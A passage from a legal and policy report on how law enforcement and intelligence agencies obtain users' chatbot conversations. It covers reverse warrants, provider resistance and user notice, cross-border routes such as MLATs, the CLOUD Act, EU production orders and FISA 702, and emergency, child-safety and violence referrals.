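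Even if each warrant matched only one account, the Maine warrant would have the stronger link to a suspect. In Maine, the suspect had sent the text to an agent, so the account's owner was almost certainly the person investigators wanted. In the arson case, the police do not know whether the arsonist ever used ChatGPT. The one person who asked about the address might be a party guest or a pizza driver, two of Pfefferkorn's examples. A provider should therefore ask what connects the text to the suspect, as well as how many accounts contain it.

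OpenAI's policy is also unclear about whether an agency needs a warrant to do the same thing. Homeland Security got one in Maine, but an agency could instead try to subpoena only the name on the account that received a certain response. OpenAI would have to search conversations to find that name. It would be sensible to require a warrant whenever the provider must search content, even if it will disclose only a name.

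### Whose data does a reverse search search?

Courts disagree about how to measure the size of a search like this. *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) sets out the alternatives: a court could look at the size of the database, the filter the police apply, or the results that come back.

In *United States v. Smith* (2024), a case about the robbery of a postal worker, Google had to search all 592 million accounts with location history turned on to find the few phones near the crime. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that this made the geofence warrant a "general" warrant, which the Fourth Amendment forbids, however few names Google eventually produced. The Colorado Supreme Court gave more weight to how the search was narrowed. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), police investigating a fatal house fire had obtained a keyword warrant, which requires a search company to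 disclose who searched for certain words. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the Colorado court reasoned that the search terms greatly reduced the intrusion and that the size of Google's database was not decisive.

If OpenAI had to look through everyone's chats to find the poem, the Maine warrant has the same defect that the Fifth Circuit found in *Smith*, and the narrowness that Pfefferkorn praised would not cure it. Judged by its filter or its results, the warrant was about as narrow as a reverse search can be. *Chatrie* did not resolve the disagreement.

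The Colorado approach seems more workable for chats, since almost any search of stored data involves checking irrelevant records. But it leaves the protection of innocent users dependent on the filter, and a conversation is harder to filter than a list of searches. The *Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in *Chatrie*, gives the example of police asking who had chatted about setting a building on fire in a certain area. Such a request would also return novelists, role-players and people who were merely curious. A request that describes a topic is therefore much more dangerous to innocent users than one that quotes an exact response.

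### How demand grew at Google

Google's experience with geofence warrants shows what may happen if chatbot companies get used to answering these requests. Google received a few geofence warrants in 2016 and almost 1,000 in 2018, according to figures from The Hill cited in a Washington Times opinion article. The Congressional Research Service puts the number at roughly 9,000 in 2019. By 2021, geofence requests made up more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States. Apple, by contrast, reported 36 geofence warrants in 2022 and 26 in 2023.

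Pfefferkorn attributes such growth to investigators hearing that a company can and will provide a certain kind of information, and then asking for it too. The comparison with Apple suggests that the data mattered at least as much as the company's willingness to share it, because Google had built an unusually large store of location records. Chatbot companies have an equally attractive store of conversations. OpenAI received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and 766 requests for content or non-content data in the first half of 2026. Its number of users also grew, and the totals do not show how many requests, if any, started from a prompt.

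Google developed its own procedures before courts or legislatures set any. For geofence warrants, it released data in stages and gave names last. Lopez (2026) recounts in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning* that in *Chatrie*, Google found 19 accounts near a credit union that had been robbed and eventually identified three of the account holders. Two of those three apparently had nothing to do with the robbery.

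Keyword warrants work similarly. Google's staff turn the warrant into a query and run it against billions of daily search records. They remove account identifiers from the results before giving them to the police to review. A query for "123 Main Street" may also return searches by someone looking for condos there. Depending on what the first warrant authorizes, the police may need a second one to get names.

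A chatbot company could copy this procedure, but removing names would protect chat users less than search users. A search for an address rarely reveals who typed it, whereas a conversation often contains the user's job, city, family and illnesses, so the police might identify people from the anonymized file. The company would do better to report the number of matches first and disclose no text until a judge has considered that number.

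### The case for and against reverse searches

In *Limiting Reverse Searches in the Stored Communications Act*, Ohm (2026) argues that the current Act probably doesn't authorize reverse searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. These searches expose the data of hundreds of millions of people to find a handful of suspects. He proposes a new Section 2703A that would ban reverse searches by default, with an initial exception only for geofence warrants. Police would have to show that they were investigating a serious crime and that the search was necessary, and the law would cap the number of people a company could identify. Because the only initial exception is for location data, the proposal would probably rule out even the Maine warrant.

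Reverse warrants can also point to the wrong person. The law professors' brief mentions Zachary McCoy and Jorge Molina, who came under false suspicion through geofence warrants and needed lawyers to clear them. Someone wrongly identified by a reverse prompt warrant would have to explain a private conversation as well as a location.

Police answer that some crimes leave no other lead. *Big Data Searches and the Future of Criminal Procedure* (Fan, 2024) describes geofence and keyword warrants as powerful ways to identify unknown perpetrators. In *Seymour*, the keyword warrant produced only five IP addresses from which someone had searched for the burned house in the previous two weeks. In Pennsylvania, police asked Google who had searched for a rape victim's address during the week of the crime, and the answer led them to the man who was later prosecuted. In *Chatrie*, the Justice Department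 also defended geofence warrants by pointing to a three-step process before a magistrate judge, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ urges Supreme Court to uphold legality of geofence warrants*.

These cases weaken the claim that reverse searches always expose many people. Few people search for an ordinary family's address in a given week, so the list of results can be short and useful. *When Queries Become Clues*, a law review note, argues on similar grounds that a keyword warrant can be valid if police limit its times, places and search terms. But successful prosecutions are a biased sample, because searches that turn up only innocent people rarely reach a court. Lopez expects judges to allow reverse searches to some extent in serious cases. That seems likely, which makes the limits providers set for themselves more important.

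### Narrowing, rejecting and going to court

A provider that finds a demand too broad can ask the agency to narrow it, for example to a shorter period or fewer categories of data. It can also reject the demand and explain why. If the agency insists, the provider can file a motion to quash, which asks a court to cancel the demand. With a warrant, filing a motion is safer than refusing to comply, because a company that ignores a court order risks contempt. Refusing an administrative subpoena carries less immediate risk, since the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce it.

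A letter objecting to a demand is often enough to stop it. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court that it had objected to more than 3,000 geofence warrants on constitutional grounds since 2022, usually by writing to the agency and declining to comply with the warrant as written. In more than 2,500 cases it never heard back. Lopez takes this as a sign that much of the information was not very important to the police. Some agencies may instead have found the evidence elsewhere or lacked the time to argue, but either way the objections protected many users with little effort.

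When letters failed, Google went to court, and judges repeatedly agreed with it. One warrant covered more than a thousand people attending funeral services at the Islamic Center of New Mexico. Another covered large parts of San Francisco for a total of two and a half days. A judge had signed each warrant Google opposed, so a provider's legal team should not assume that a signature means someone has considered the effect on other users.

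Lopez gives another reason to object early. Most judges who later review a search are deciding whether to exclude evidence against a defendant, so they see only searches that found something. They also consider only the defendant's rights, not those of the other people whose data the police obtained. The provider may be the only one who ever objects on those people's behalf.

It is unclear whether chatbot companies will go this far. Anthropic reports that it challenges or rejects requests that are overly broad, vague or otherwise legally deficient, but it does not say whether any challenge has reached a court. Pfefferkorn wrote in March 2026 that it was not yet known whether OpenAI and its competitors would resist. There is no well-documented case of OpenAI or Anthropic asking a court to quash a government demand for users' chats, although such a case could be under seal. Google runs a chatbot,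 Gemini, but the geofence demands it challenged were for location records.

In the copyright litigation, OpenAI cited its users' privacy when it opposed giving the private plaintiffs the 20 million conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang found that it had not explained how users' privacy was at risk given the protective order in the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The dispute is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a prosecutor's demand, because OpenAI was the defendant and had its own reasons to withhold the logs.

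EFF wants chatbot companies to commit publicly to fighting bulk orders in court. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's government request policy includes that commitment. A company could promise to challenge any order to search all users' conversations for unknown suspects, even though it cannot sensibly promise to litigate every demand.

### Telling the user

The user often has better reasons to object than the provider does, because the user knows whether a conversation was about a novel, whether it included advice from a lawyer, and whether an agency has a grudge against them. But the user can act only if notice of the demand arrives before the company hands over the data.

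OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosure unless the law prohibits it. It may withhold notice in "exceptional circumstances", such as an emergency where notice could cause danger, or when notice would be counterproductive because someone else has taken over the account. It may also tell users about a preservation request, which could give them more time to find a lawyer, but it does not promise to. Anthropic also promises to notify users, unless the law prohibits it, there is an emergency, or children are at risk of harm. It does not say it will notify them before disclosure, and it should, because a user cannot stop a disclosure that has already happened.

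The most common legal bar to telling the user is a nondisclosure order. Under section 2705 of the Stored Communications Act, a court can forbid a provider from telling anyone about a warrant, subpoena or court order for as long as the court considers appropriate. The agency must give the court reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or the intimidation of witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardize the investigation. When the agency must notify the user itself, the same section lets it delay that notice for up to 90 days at a time, but the delay alone does not prohibit the provider from telling the user.

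Under a nondisclosure order, only the provider can contest the demand. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI will go to court in these cases and whether it has ever tried to get such an order lifted. At a minimum, a provider should record when each order expires and tell the user about the demand then. OpenAI promises this delayed notice, but Anthropic's policy does not mention it.

Staff also need to check whether secrecy is ordered or only requested. Agencies often ask a company to keep a subpoena secret without getting a court order. A company that treats such a request as binding denies the user a chance to object, even though the law doesn't require the company to stay silent.

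### Homeland Security's subpoenas against critics

A retired man near Philadelphia was able to object to a government demand because Google told him about it. The ABA Journal's *Homeland Security is targeting Americans with this secretive legal weapon* identifies him only as Jon. In October 2025 he emailed a government prosecutor and urged him to show "common sense and decency" in the case of an Afghan whom DHS was trying to deport. Five hours later, Google informed him that DHS had subpoenaed information about his account. It was an administrative subpoena, which no judge had reviewed.

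DHS subpoenaed Google for the times and durations of his online sessions, his IP and physical addresses, a list of the Google services he used, and his credit card, driver's license and Social Security numbers. DHS also asked Google not to tell him about the subpoena, but Google did. Before he had seen it, two Homeland Security agents and a local police officer came to his house to ask about the email. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) later moved to quash the subpoena on his behalf, and DHS withdrew it in February 2026, according to EFF.

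Google's notice barely gave Jon a chance to contest the subpoena. It gave him seven days to file a motion in federal court and did not include the subpoena. One lawyer asked him how he could challenge a document he did not have. Google sent him a copy 22 days after the notice, and two hours after a reporter had asked about his case. The ACLU's motion could still help only because Google had not yet given DHS the data. A chatbot company should attach the demand to its notice, with any legally required redactions, and offer a simple way to ask for more time.

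Jon's case is one of many. EFF has collected DHS demands from 2025 and 2026 for data about people who documented immigration raids, criticized officials or attended protests. DHS withdrew several after users went to court, including demands to Meta about accounts that tracked raids in Pennsylvania and Southern California. In the second half of 2025, DHS sought data on 11 Reddit accounts that had criticized Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and it withdrew three subpoenas after Reddit itself objected. T-Mobile, by contrast, disclosed data about a journalist and others on the same day as the demand. The ABA Journal reports that T-Mobile says it notifies users when the law requires it.

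These examples do not show how often resistance succeeds, because most subpoenas become public only when someone learns of them and objects. A withdrawal also leaves the demand's legality undecided, and in two cases prosecutors replaced the withdrawn demand with a grand jury subpoena. Still, DHS's repeated withdrawals suggest that it doubted some of these demands would survive review by a judge. Seven of the demands on EFF's list relied on a customs statute, 19 U.S.C. § 1509, whose use DHS's own inspector general has criticized. To apply the first item on OpenAI's checklist to an administrative subpoena, a company therefore has to read the statute the agency cites and check whether it covers that kind of investigation.

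Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly confirmed to have received a subpoena of this kind. EFF's list names neither company, but EFF considers the list an undercount and notes that only Reddit appears to report DHS subpoenas separately. Anthropic's government requests report puts subpoenas and some court orders in a single non-content category, so readers could not tell a subpoena aimed at a critic from one in a fraud case.

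OpenAI and Anthropic hold much of the kind of information that DHS sought from Google, and both accept a subpoena for it. To identify the author of an anonymous, AI-written post about ICE, an agency could send the text to the chatbot's provider and ask whose account produced it.

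## Answering demands from other countries

A French judge's order does not automatically bind a company in San Francisco, so a foreign agency that wants a user's chats has to find a legal route to get them from the company. Some routes take days and others take most of a year. American agencies can get foreigners' chats much more directly because many of the largest chatbot companies are in the United States.

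### Which company serves the user

OpenAI assigns users to OpenAI Ireland or OpenAI US based on where they live, not their nationality. An American living in Lyon is a customer of OpenAI Ireland, which operates under Irish law.

OpenAI US gives American agencies non-content data, such as a user's name, on a subpoena, which a prosecutor can issue without a judge's approval. OpenAI Ireland asks Irish agencies for a "judicially-authorised order" before it discloses any user data, including a name.

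Both OpenAI companies normally expect foreign agencies to go through their own governments, but either may accept a foreign order directly "in some cases". The order must be one that would bind a company in the requesting country, and disclosure must be consistent with the law where the OpenAI company operates, international human rights norms and OpenAI's own policies. The human rights condition lets OpenAI refuse a legally valid order from a country that jails people for criticizing its ruler. But OpenAI does not name the countries or offenses that qualify, so agencies and users cannot predict which orders it will refuse.

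The split determines which company answers a demand, but the other company may hold the chats. When OpenAI moved its European users to the Irish company in 2024, it planned to keep sending most of their data to San Francisco for processing, according to CPO Magazine. OpenAI US may therefore hold a Lyon user's chats on the Irish company's behalf.

### Direct requests, treaties and letters rogatory

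The simplest route is direct voluntary compliance, in which a foreign agency sends its own country's order to the provider, which decides whether to comply. The Stored Communications Act (SCA) allows this for account details, because its limits on giving non-content data to government agencies apply only to American ones. But it generally forbids a covered provider to give content to a foreign agency. There is no typical response time, since OpenAI sets itself no deadline and the agency may have no practical way to enforce its order.

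For content, the traditional route is a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), under which one state asks another to obtain evidence through its own courts. A French request to the United States would go through these steps:

1. A French prosecutor or investigating judge describes the offense, the evidence and the account.
2. The French justice ministry sends the request to the US Department of Justice.
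3. American officials check it against the treaty and US law, and often ask for more facts.
4. A federal prosecutor applies to an American judge for a warrant.
5. OpenAI checks the warrant as it would any other and gives the data to the American authorities, who forward it to France.

Mutual legal assistance takes 10 months on average, according to a European Commission figure cited in *The eight-hour clock starts today*, an article about the new European rules in the trade newsletter ComplexDiscovery. OpenAI US will preserve an account for only 180 days. If the user deletes a chat in the meantime, OpenAI could erase it before the warrant arrives. Agencies that use this route should plan for the gap, which providers could close by extending preservation while a treaty request is pending.

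Countries without a suitable treaty can use letters rogatory, in which a court in one country asks a court in another for help, usually through diplomats. The receiving court decides whether to assist. The US State Department warns that the process can take a year or more.

### Agreements under the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute, allows the US government to make agreements with selected countries that let their orders go directly to American companies (18 U.S.C. § 2523). The foreign agency obtains an order under its own law, its government checks that the order meets the agreement's terms, and the company receives it without a separate review by the Justice Department or an American judge. The order and the law behind it set the deadline, so the agency avoids the long wait for a request to pass between governments.

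The United States has agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia and has announced talks with Canada and the European Union, according to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*. Richard Salgado warned in an August 2026 article for the Cross-Border Data Forum that Canada's surveillance plans could jeopardize an agreement with that country. The British agreement matters for ChatGPT because OpenAI US serves users in Britain. For example, police in Manchester could use the agreement to seek a local suspect's chats in a serious case.

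A foreign government with a CLOUD Act agreement can send orders directly to an American provider, but it may not target people in the United States. The agreement lifts the American ban on disclosure without requiring the provider to comply, so any penalty for refusing has to come from the foreign country's own law. A provider that receives such an order should first check where the target lives, because the agreement would not protect the disclosure if the target lived in the United States.

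### The European Production Order

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, created a faster route by letting an authority in one member state send a binding demand directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. It has applied since August 18, 2026, in every member state except Denmark. The law firm Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) explains that it does not matter where the data is stored.

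The data sought determines who must approve the order. A prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber details or for data that only identifies a user. An order for content needs approval from a judge, a court or an investigating judge, and the offense must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The provider then has 10 days to produce the data, or eight hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. A separate European Preservation Order prevents data from being deleted for 60 days and can be extended once by 30 days.

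*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) points out that providers receive a standard certificate rather than the order itself. A provider can object that the certificate is incomplete or obviously wrong, that it does not have the data, or that compliance would break another country's law. But the certificate need not include the evidence behind the order, so the provider has little chance of spotting a weak case. The issuing state's law also generally determines when the user learns of the demand, so OpenAI may be unable to keep its promise to tell users before disclosure. Fines for ignoring an order can reach 2% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

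Whether the Regulation covers chatbots is less certain. The legal definition, which the Irish government reproduces in gov.ie's *Definitions*, includes online services that let users communicate with each other. It also includes services that store or process data for users, if storage is "a defining component" of the service. The law firm Reed Smith reads the first part as excluding services where users communicate only with the provider, but including any service that lets users message each other, even as a minor feature.

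ChatGPT probably meets this definition. In late 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats, which let several people take part in one conversation. ChatGPT also keeps histories, files and memories that users come back to, so storage seems to be more than a by-product. The storage argument also applies to Claude. A shop's help assistant with no accounts and no saved history would probably fall outside the Regulation. API services are harder to classify because some features store conversations and others keep nothing. Even when the Regulation covers a service, authorities must sometimes send the order to the business customer that controls the data, as the law firm Covington (2023) notes.

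The Irish government leaves each provider to assess whether the Regulation covers its services. Nobody tells providers in advance that they are covered, so a company that wrongly concludes it isn't may not find out until a demand arrives.

Chatbot companies have disclosed little about how they prepared for the Regulation. OpenAI's policy, which took effect in January 2026, includes no procedure for European Production Orders. It still directs agencies outside Ireland mainly to government channels, which is out of date if the Regulation covers ChatGPT. The company may well have an internal process that agencies and users cannot see.

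Many governments were not ready either. By late July, only 11 of the 27 member states had adopted the necessary national laws. Ireland was one of them, and its justice minister expects more than 600 providers to name an address there for orders and to receive hundreds of thousands of orders a year. ZwillGen's *EU e-Evidence* (2026) advises American providers to set up a way to receive orders at any hour and to rehearse with a mock emergency order. The rehearsal seems especially useful for a chatbot company with lawyers in California, because an order sent from Paris at noon would reach them at three in the morning.

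### French police and two ChatGPT users

Suppose French police are investigating a fraud. They want the ChatGPT conversations of a suspect in Lyon and of a possible accomplice in Ohio.

| | User in Lyon | User in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Company that answers | OpenAI Ireland | OpenAI US |
| Route to content | European Production Order, if the Regulation covers ChatGPT | MLAT request |
| Route to account details | European Production Order | French order sent directly, if OpenAI agrees; otherwise MLAT request |
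| Who approves access to content | A French judge | The US Justice Department and an American judge |
| Time for content | 10 days, or longer if OpenAI objects | About 10 months on average |
| Main conflict of laws | The SCA may forbid disclosure that French law requires | A French order cannot override the SCA or US constitutional limits |

For the Lyon user, an investigating judge approves the order and sends the certificate to OpenAI Ireland. French authorities must also notify Ireland unless both the crime and the suspect's home have an adequate link to France. If notified, Irish officials could refuse on a few grounds, such as legal privilege, press freedom or a manifest breach of fundamental rights. In this case the crime and the suspect are both French, so French authorities need not notify Ireland, and OpenAI may be the only party outside France that examines the demand before disclosure.

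If OpenAI US holds the chats, the SCA may forbid it to release them. OpenAI Ireland could then file a reasoned objection under Article 17 of the Regulation within the 10 days, which would suspend the order while a French court weighs the two countries' interests. The company would have to explain why American law prohibits the disclosure, since storing the data in California is not enough on its own. Its case would be weaker if staff in Dublin could retrieve the chats themselves.

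Judge Corley's December ruling makes that objection harder to raise, because the SCA is the main American obstacle to disclosure and OpenAI failed to show her that it covers ChatGPT. Wrongly complying or wrongly refusing could be expensive for a provider. The Regulation protects a provider that complies in good faith, but an American court hearing a user's lawsuit need not honor that protection.

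French police might try to get the Ohio user's data faster by sending OpenAI Ireland a second production order. ZwillGen notes that an order may seek data that a US affiliate controls. But the Regulation does not cover services that a company offers only outside the EU, and OpenAI could argue that a different company serves people in Ohio. The police could respond that ChatGPT is the same service in both places. OpenAI appears to have the better argument, although courts have not yet ruled on it.

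The police would then need an MLAT request for the Ohio user's conversations. An American judge must find probable cause, so the French police have to provide evidence connecting this account to the fraud. The outcome also depends on the offense. For example, American authorities would probably refuse to help with a case of Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France but is protected by the First Amendment. While the request is pending, OpenAI US could give French police the user's name and IP addresses in response to a French order.

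An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove the conflict over the Lyon user's chats. It would probably not help with the Ohio user's chats if it followed the British and Australian agreements, which protect people in the United States from direct foreign orders.

### American warrants for chats abroad

A US agency can demand the Lyon user's chats without asking the French government. The CLOUD Act requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. An agent can serve a warrant on OpenAI US, which probably has control of the chats if it processes them. Storing data in Europe may reduce delay or satisfy a customer's own rules, but US agencies can still use a warrant to obtain it.

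In the second half of 2025, US law enforcement sent Microsoft 5,587 demands for consumer data, and 115 of these were warrants for content stored outside the United States. Microsoft also gave American agencies content from three foreign business customers whose data was stored abroad, one of them in Europe. These figures exclude foreigners whose data Microsoft stores in the United States. That group could be large at a chatbot company that processes most of its data there.

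European law can conflict with such a warrant. Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognizes a foreign court's order to transfer personal data only if an international agreement supports it, although a company may have another legal ground for the transfer. The CLOUD Act gives providers a procedure for contesting a warrant that conflicts with another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States. France has no such agreement, so OpenAI would have to rely on the older principle of comity, under which courts consider other countries' interests.

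### Section 702 after its repeal

Intelligence agencies have also used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let them collect foreign intelligence by targeting non-Americans they reasonably believed to be abroad, without a warrant for each target. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the program's rules each year but not the individual targets. The government then sent companies directives ordering them to help. Agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

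The law expired on June 12, 2026, but the surveillance continues because the court approved another year of collection in March and existing directives remain binding until they expire. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that favors reform, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, and reports that companies face fines of at least $250,000 a day for disobeying a valid directive. According to Fortune (2026), the court can also force a company to comply, as it did with Yahoo in 2008 after an earlier surveillance law lapsed.

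It is less clear whether the government can send a first directive to a new company after the repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the transition rules preserve any "order, authorization, or directive" already in effect. A chatbot company could argue that a new directive was not already in effect. The government could answer that the March authorization still allows it to issue new directives.

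Congress has not settled the law's future. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that some senior Democrats want to renew it before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics want major reforms first. In mid-November, negotiators had not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defense bill. The main dispute is whether to require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications, a requirement that would not protect the user in Lyon.

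AI providers very likely meet FISA's definition of a company that must help the government. FISA covers both kinds of provider that the SCA covers, electronic communication services and remote computing services, and Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies are at least one of the two. A chapter published by the law firm Alston & Bird counts Google and Facebook as remote computing services because they offer storage to the public, often for free. ChatGPT stores conversations for the public on similar terms.

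Congress also widened section 702's definition of a service provider in 2024, after the surveillance court found that one unnamed company fell outside it. The court had examined that company's services one by one, according to ZwillGen, so it might treat a provider's consumer chatbot and its API differently. The wider definition, which GovInfo publishes, includes any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. A chatbot company has such equipment, so it could have to produce chats under section 702 even if a court decides that it is neither an ECS nor an RCS and therefore has no duty under the SCA to keep them from the government. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition.

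Nobody has publicly confirmed that OpenAI or Anthropic has received a directive, but this is weak evidence that they haven't, because recipients are not allowed to disclose individual FISA orders and can report totals only in broad bands. Microsoft reported that FISA orders for content affected between 33,500 and 33,999 accounts in the first half of 2025. Comparable orders to a chatbot company could involve far more people than its criminal warrants do.

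An agency that collects a foreigner's email also collects messages from any Americans who wrote to that person. Collecting chatbot conversations affects Americans less, because the other party is usually a model. But a foreign user may still paste in an American colleague's messages or invite an American to a group chat.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese providers

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company with a popular free chatbot, said in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers in China, so Chinese agencies don't need a treaty to ask for a foreigner's chats. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares DeepSeek with four other chatbots, but its first part covers what companies themselves do with chats, such as training on them and having people review them.

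Chinese law gives the state broad powers to demand data. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, although lawyers disagree about how far that duty goes. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data for criminal or national security investigations. The agencies need internal approval under "strict" procedures, but the law does not require a judge to review the demand.

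The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the Chinese authorities' permission. If the Lyon suspect had used DeepSeek, a French order would have conflicted with that ban. A subsidiary in a third country would not necessarily solve the problem for users of other Chinese chatbots, because the parent company might still control the data and Chinese agencies could order it to retrieve the chats.

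Regulators have found problems with DeepSeek's handling of data, but none of their published findings shows that the Chinese state obtained a particular user's chats:

- Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italians' data in January 2025, after the company responded that European law did not apply to it.
- South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without proper consent. DeepSeek stopped those transfers.
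- Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google in June 2025 as unlawful, because DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data received protection in China equivalent to Europe's.

The Korean finding is the most concrete, but it concerns a transfer to another business. In June 2025, Reuters reported that an unnamed American official had accused DeepSeek of sharing user information with Chinese surveillance agencies. The official published no evidence. No case has been proven, but that is only slightly reassuring because neither the company nor the state would be likely to disclose one. It's reasonable to treat access by Chinese agencies as a serious legal risk without claiming that it has happened.

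The risk comes from DeepSeek's service, not from the models themselves. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so another company can run them on servers elsewhere. Users of that company's service have to consider where the company is located and which laws govern it. If someone runs a model on their own computer, their chats don't have to reach any provider.

### Mistral as a European comparison

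French police can reach Mistral, a chatbot company in Paris, more easily, because an order for the Lyon user's chats would be an ordinary domestic demand. They would not need to send a certificate to Dublin, and probably no American company would hold the data. German police could send a European Production Order to Mistral's address in France if its service meets the Regulation's definition.

A European provider such as Mistral still has to consider American demands. The CLOUD Act can apply to a foreign company with sufficient contacts with the United States, where Mistral does business. If a provider rents servers from an American cloud company, an agency could also seek the data from that company. Microsoft tries to redirect such demands to the customer, but it does not always succeed.

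French intelligence services can also seek connection data from online companies if the prime minister authorizes it after an oversight commission gives its opinion. A user who chooses Mistral to avoid American demands therefore gets a provider from which the French state can demand data more directly.

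## Emergencies and reports a company makes on its own initiative

Chatbot conversations can reach the police without a warrant, a subpoena or a treaty request. An agency may ask for data because someone's life is at risk. US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find. A provider may also choose to refer a user who seems likely to hurt someone. No judge reviews the data beforehand in any of these cases, so the provider's staff must decide whether each case meets the standard for disclosure.

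| | Emergency disclosure | Child-safety report | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | An agency | The provider | The provider |
| Compulsory in the US? | No | Yes, once the provider knows of the material | No |
| Test | A good-faith belief that danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material or certain related crimes | The provider's own criteria |
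| Who receives the data | The agency that asked | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | The police, sometimes by way of another agency |

### When an agency says it cannot wait

A detective looking for a kidnapped child may learn that the suspect uses ChatGPT. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act (SCA) lets a covered provider give the detective information without waiting for a judge. The danger must be to someone's life or physical safety, so a fraud suspect's imminent escape by plane does not qualify. The exception for content covers only communications "relating to the emergency", which excludes the kidnapping suspect's old chats about a tax return.

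OpenAI seems not to disclose data for most emergency requests. In the second half of 2025, it received 10 and disclosed data in response to one. Over the same period, it disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests. The figures do not show whether the other nine requests failed the emergency test or OpenAI found no matching account. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

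Impostors can also exploit the urgency of emergency requests. In 2021, hackers posing as police used forged ones to get customer data from Apple and Meta. A reviewer should call the agency back on a number found independently, ask why a warrant would come too late, and write down the answers. A provider that withholds notice during an emergency should at least notify the user once the danger has passed, because otherwise no one may ever discover a mistaken disclosure.

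### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it. NCMEC, a nonprofit that Congress has given a formal role, passes the reports to police. Providers that knowingly fail to report face large fines, but the law does not require them to look for the material.

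OpenAI and Anthropic search for such material anyway. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) breaks down the 15,079 reports the company filed in the first half of 2026. Hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known images, produced 12,614 of them. A classifier that looks for uncatalogued images produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned conduct such as grooming or trafficking. These categories don't account for the remaining 254 reports.

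Hash matches are very reliable, but a classifier judges images that no person has yet identified as abuse. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had flagged photographs a father took of his toddler's infection to show a doctor. The police cleared him. Providers should therefore have a person check classifier results before filing a report, and publish separate figures for the two methods, as Anthropic does.

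OpenAI filed 126,597 child-safety reports in the same six months, about 700 a day and roughly 870 for each of the 146 government demands for content it received. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because one user can generate many reports, a report may contain a single image rather than a conversation, and some demands may have followed from reports. Even so, OpenAI discloses far more information about users because of its own monitoring than in response to government demands for their chats. The company released another detection tool in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, so the number of reports may rise further.

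The reporting duty in Section 2258A applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, the same two categories that the SCA uses. If a court held that ChatGPT is neither, the statute would no longer require OpenAI to report abuse material, though OpenAI could still do so voluntarily.

### From a flagged chat to a call to the police

Threats of violence are harder to handle because US law generally lets the provider decide whether to report them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how a provider decides.

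1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and lists of blocked terms.
2. Trained staff read what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time.
3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, finds a violation, or escalates the case. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user and tries to close the user's other accounts.
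4. For the small number of cases that suggest serious harm in the real world, investigators assess the level of risk against "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

OpenAI uses different standards for banning a user and for referring one to law enforcement. It needs to find only that the user broke its rules to impose a ban, and most bans for violence do not lead to a referral. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way for them to contest a referral or find out about one.

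The test for a referral concerns harm to other people. When users talk about harming themselves, ChatGPT directs them to crisis services, and OpenAI may alert the parents of a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. As measures short of a ban, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

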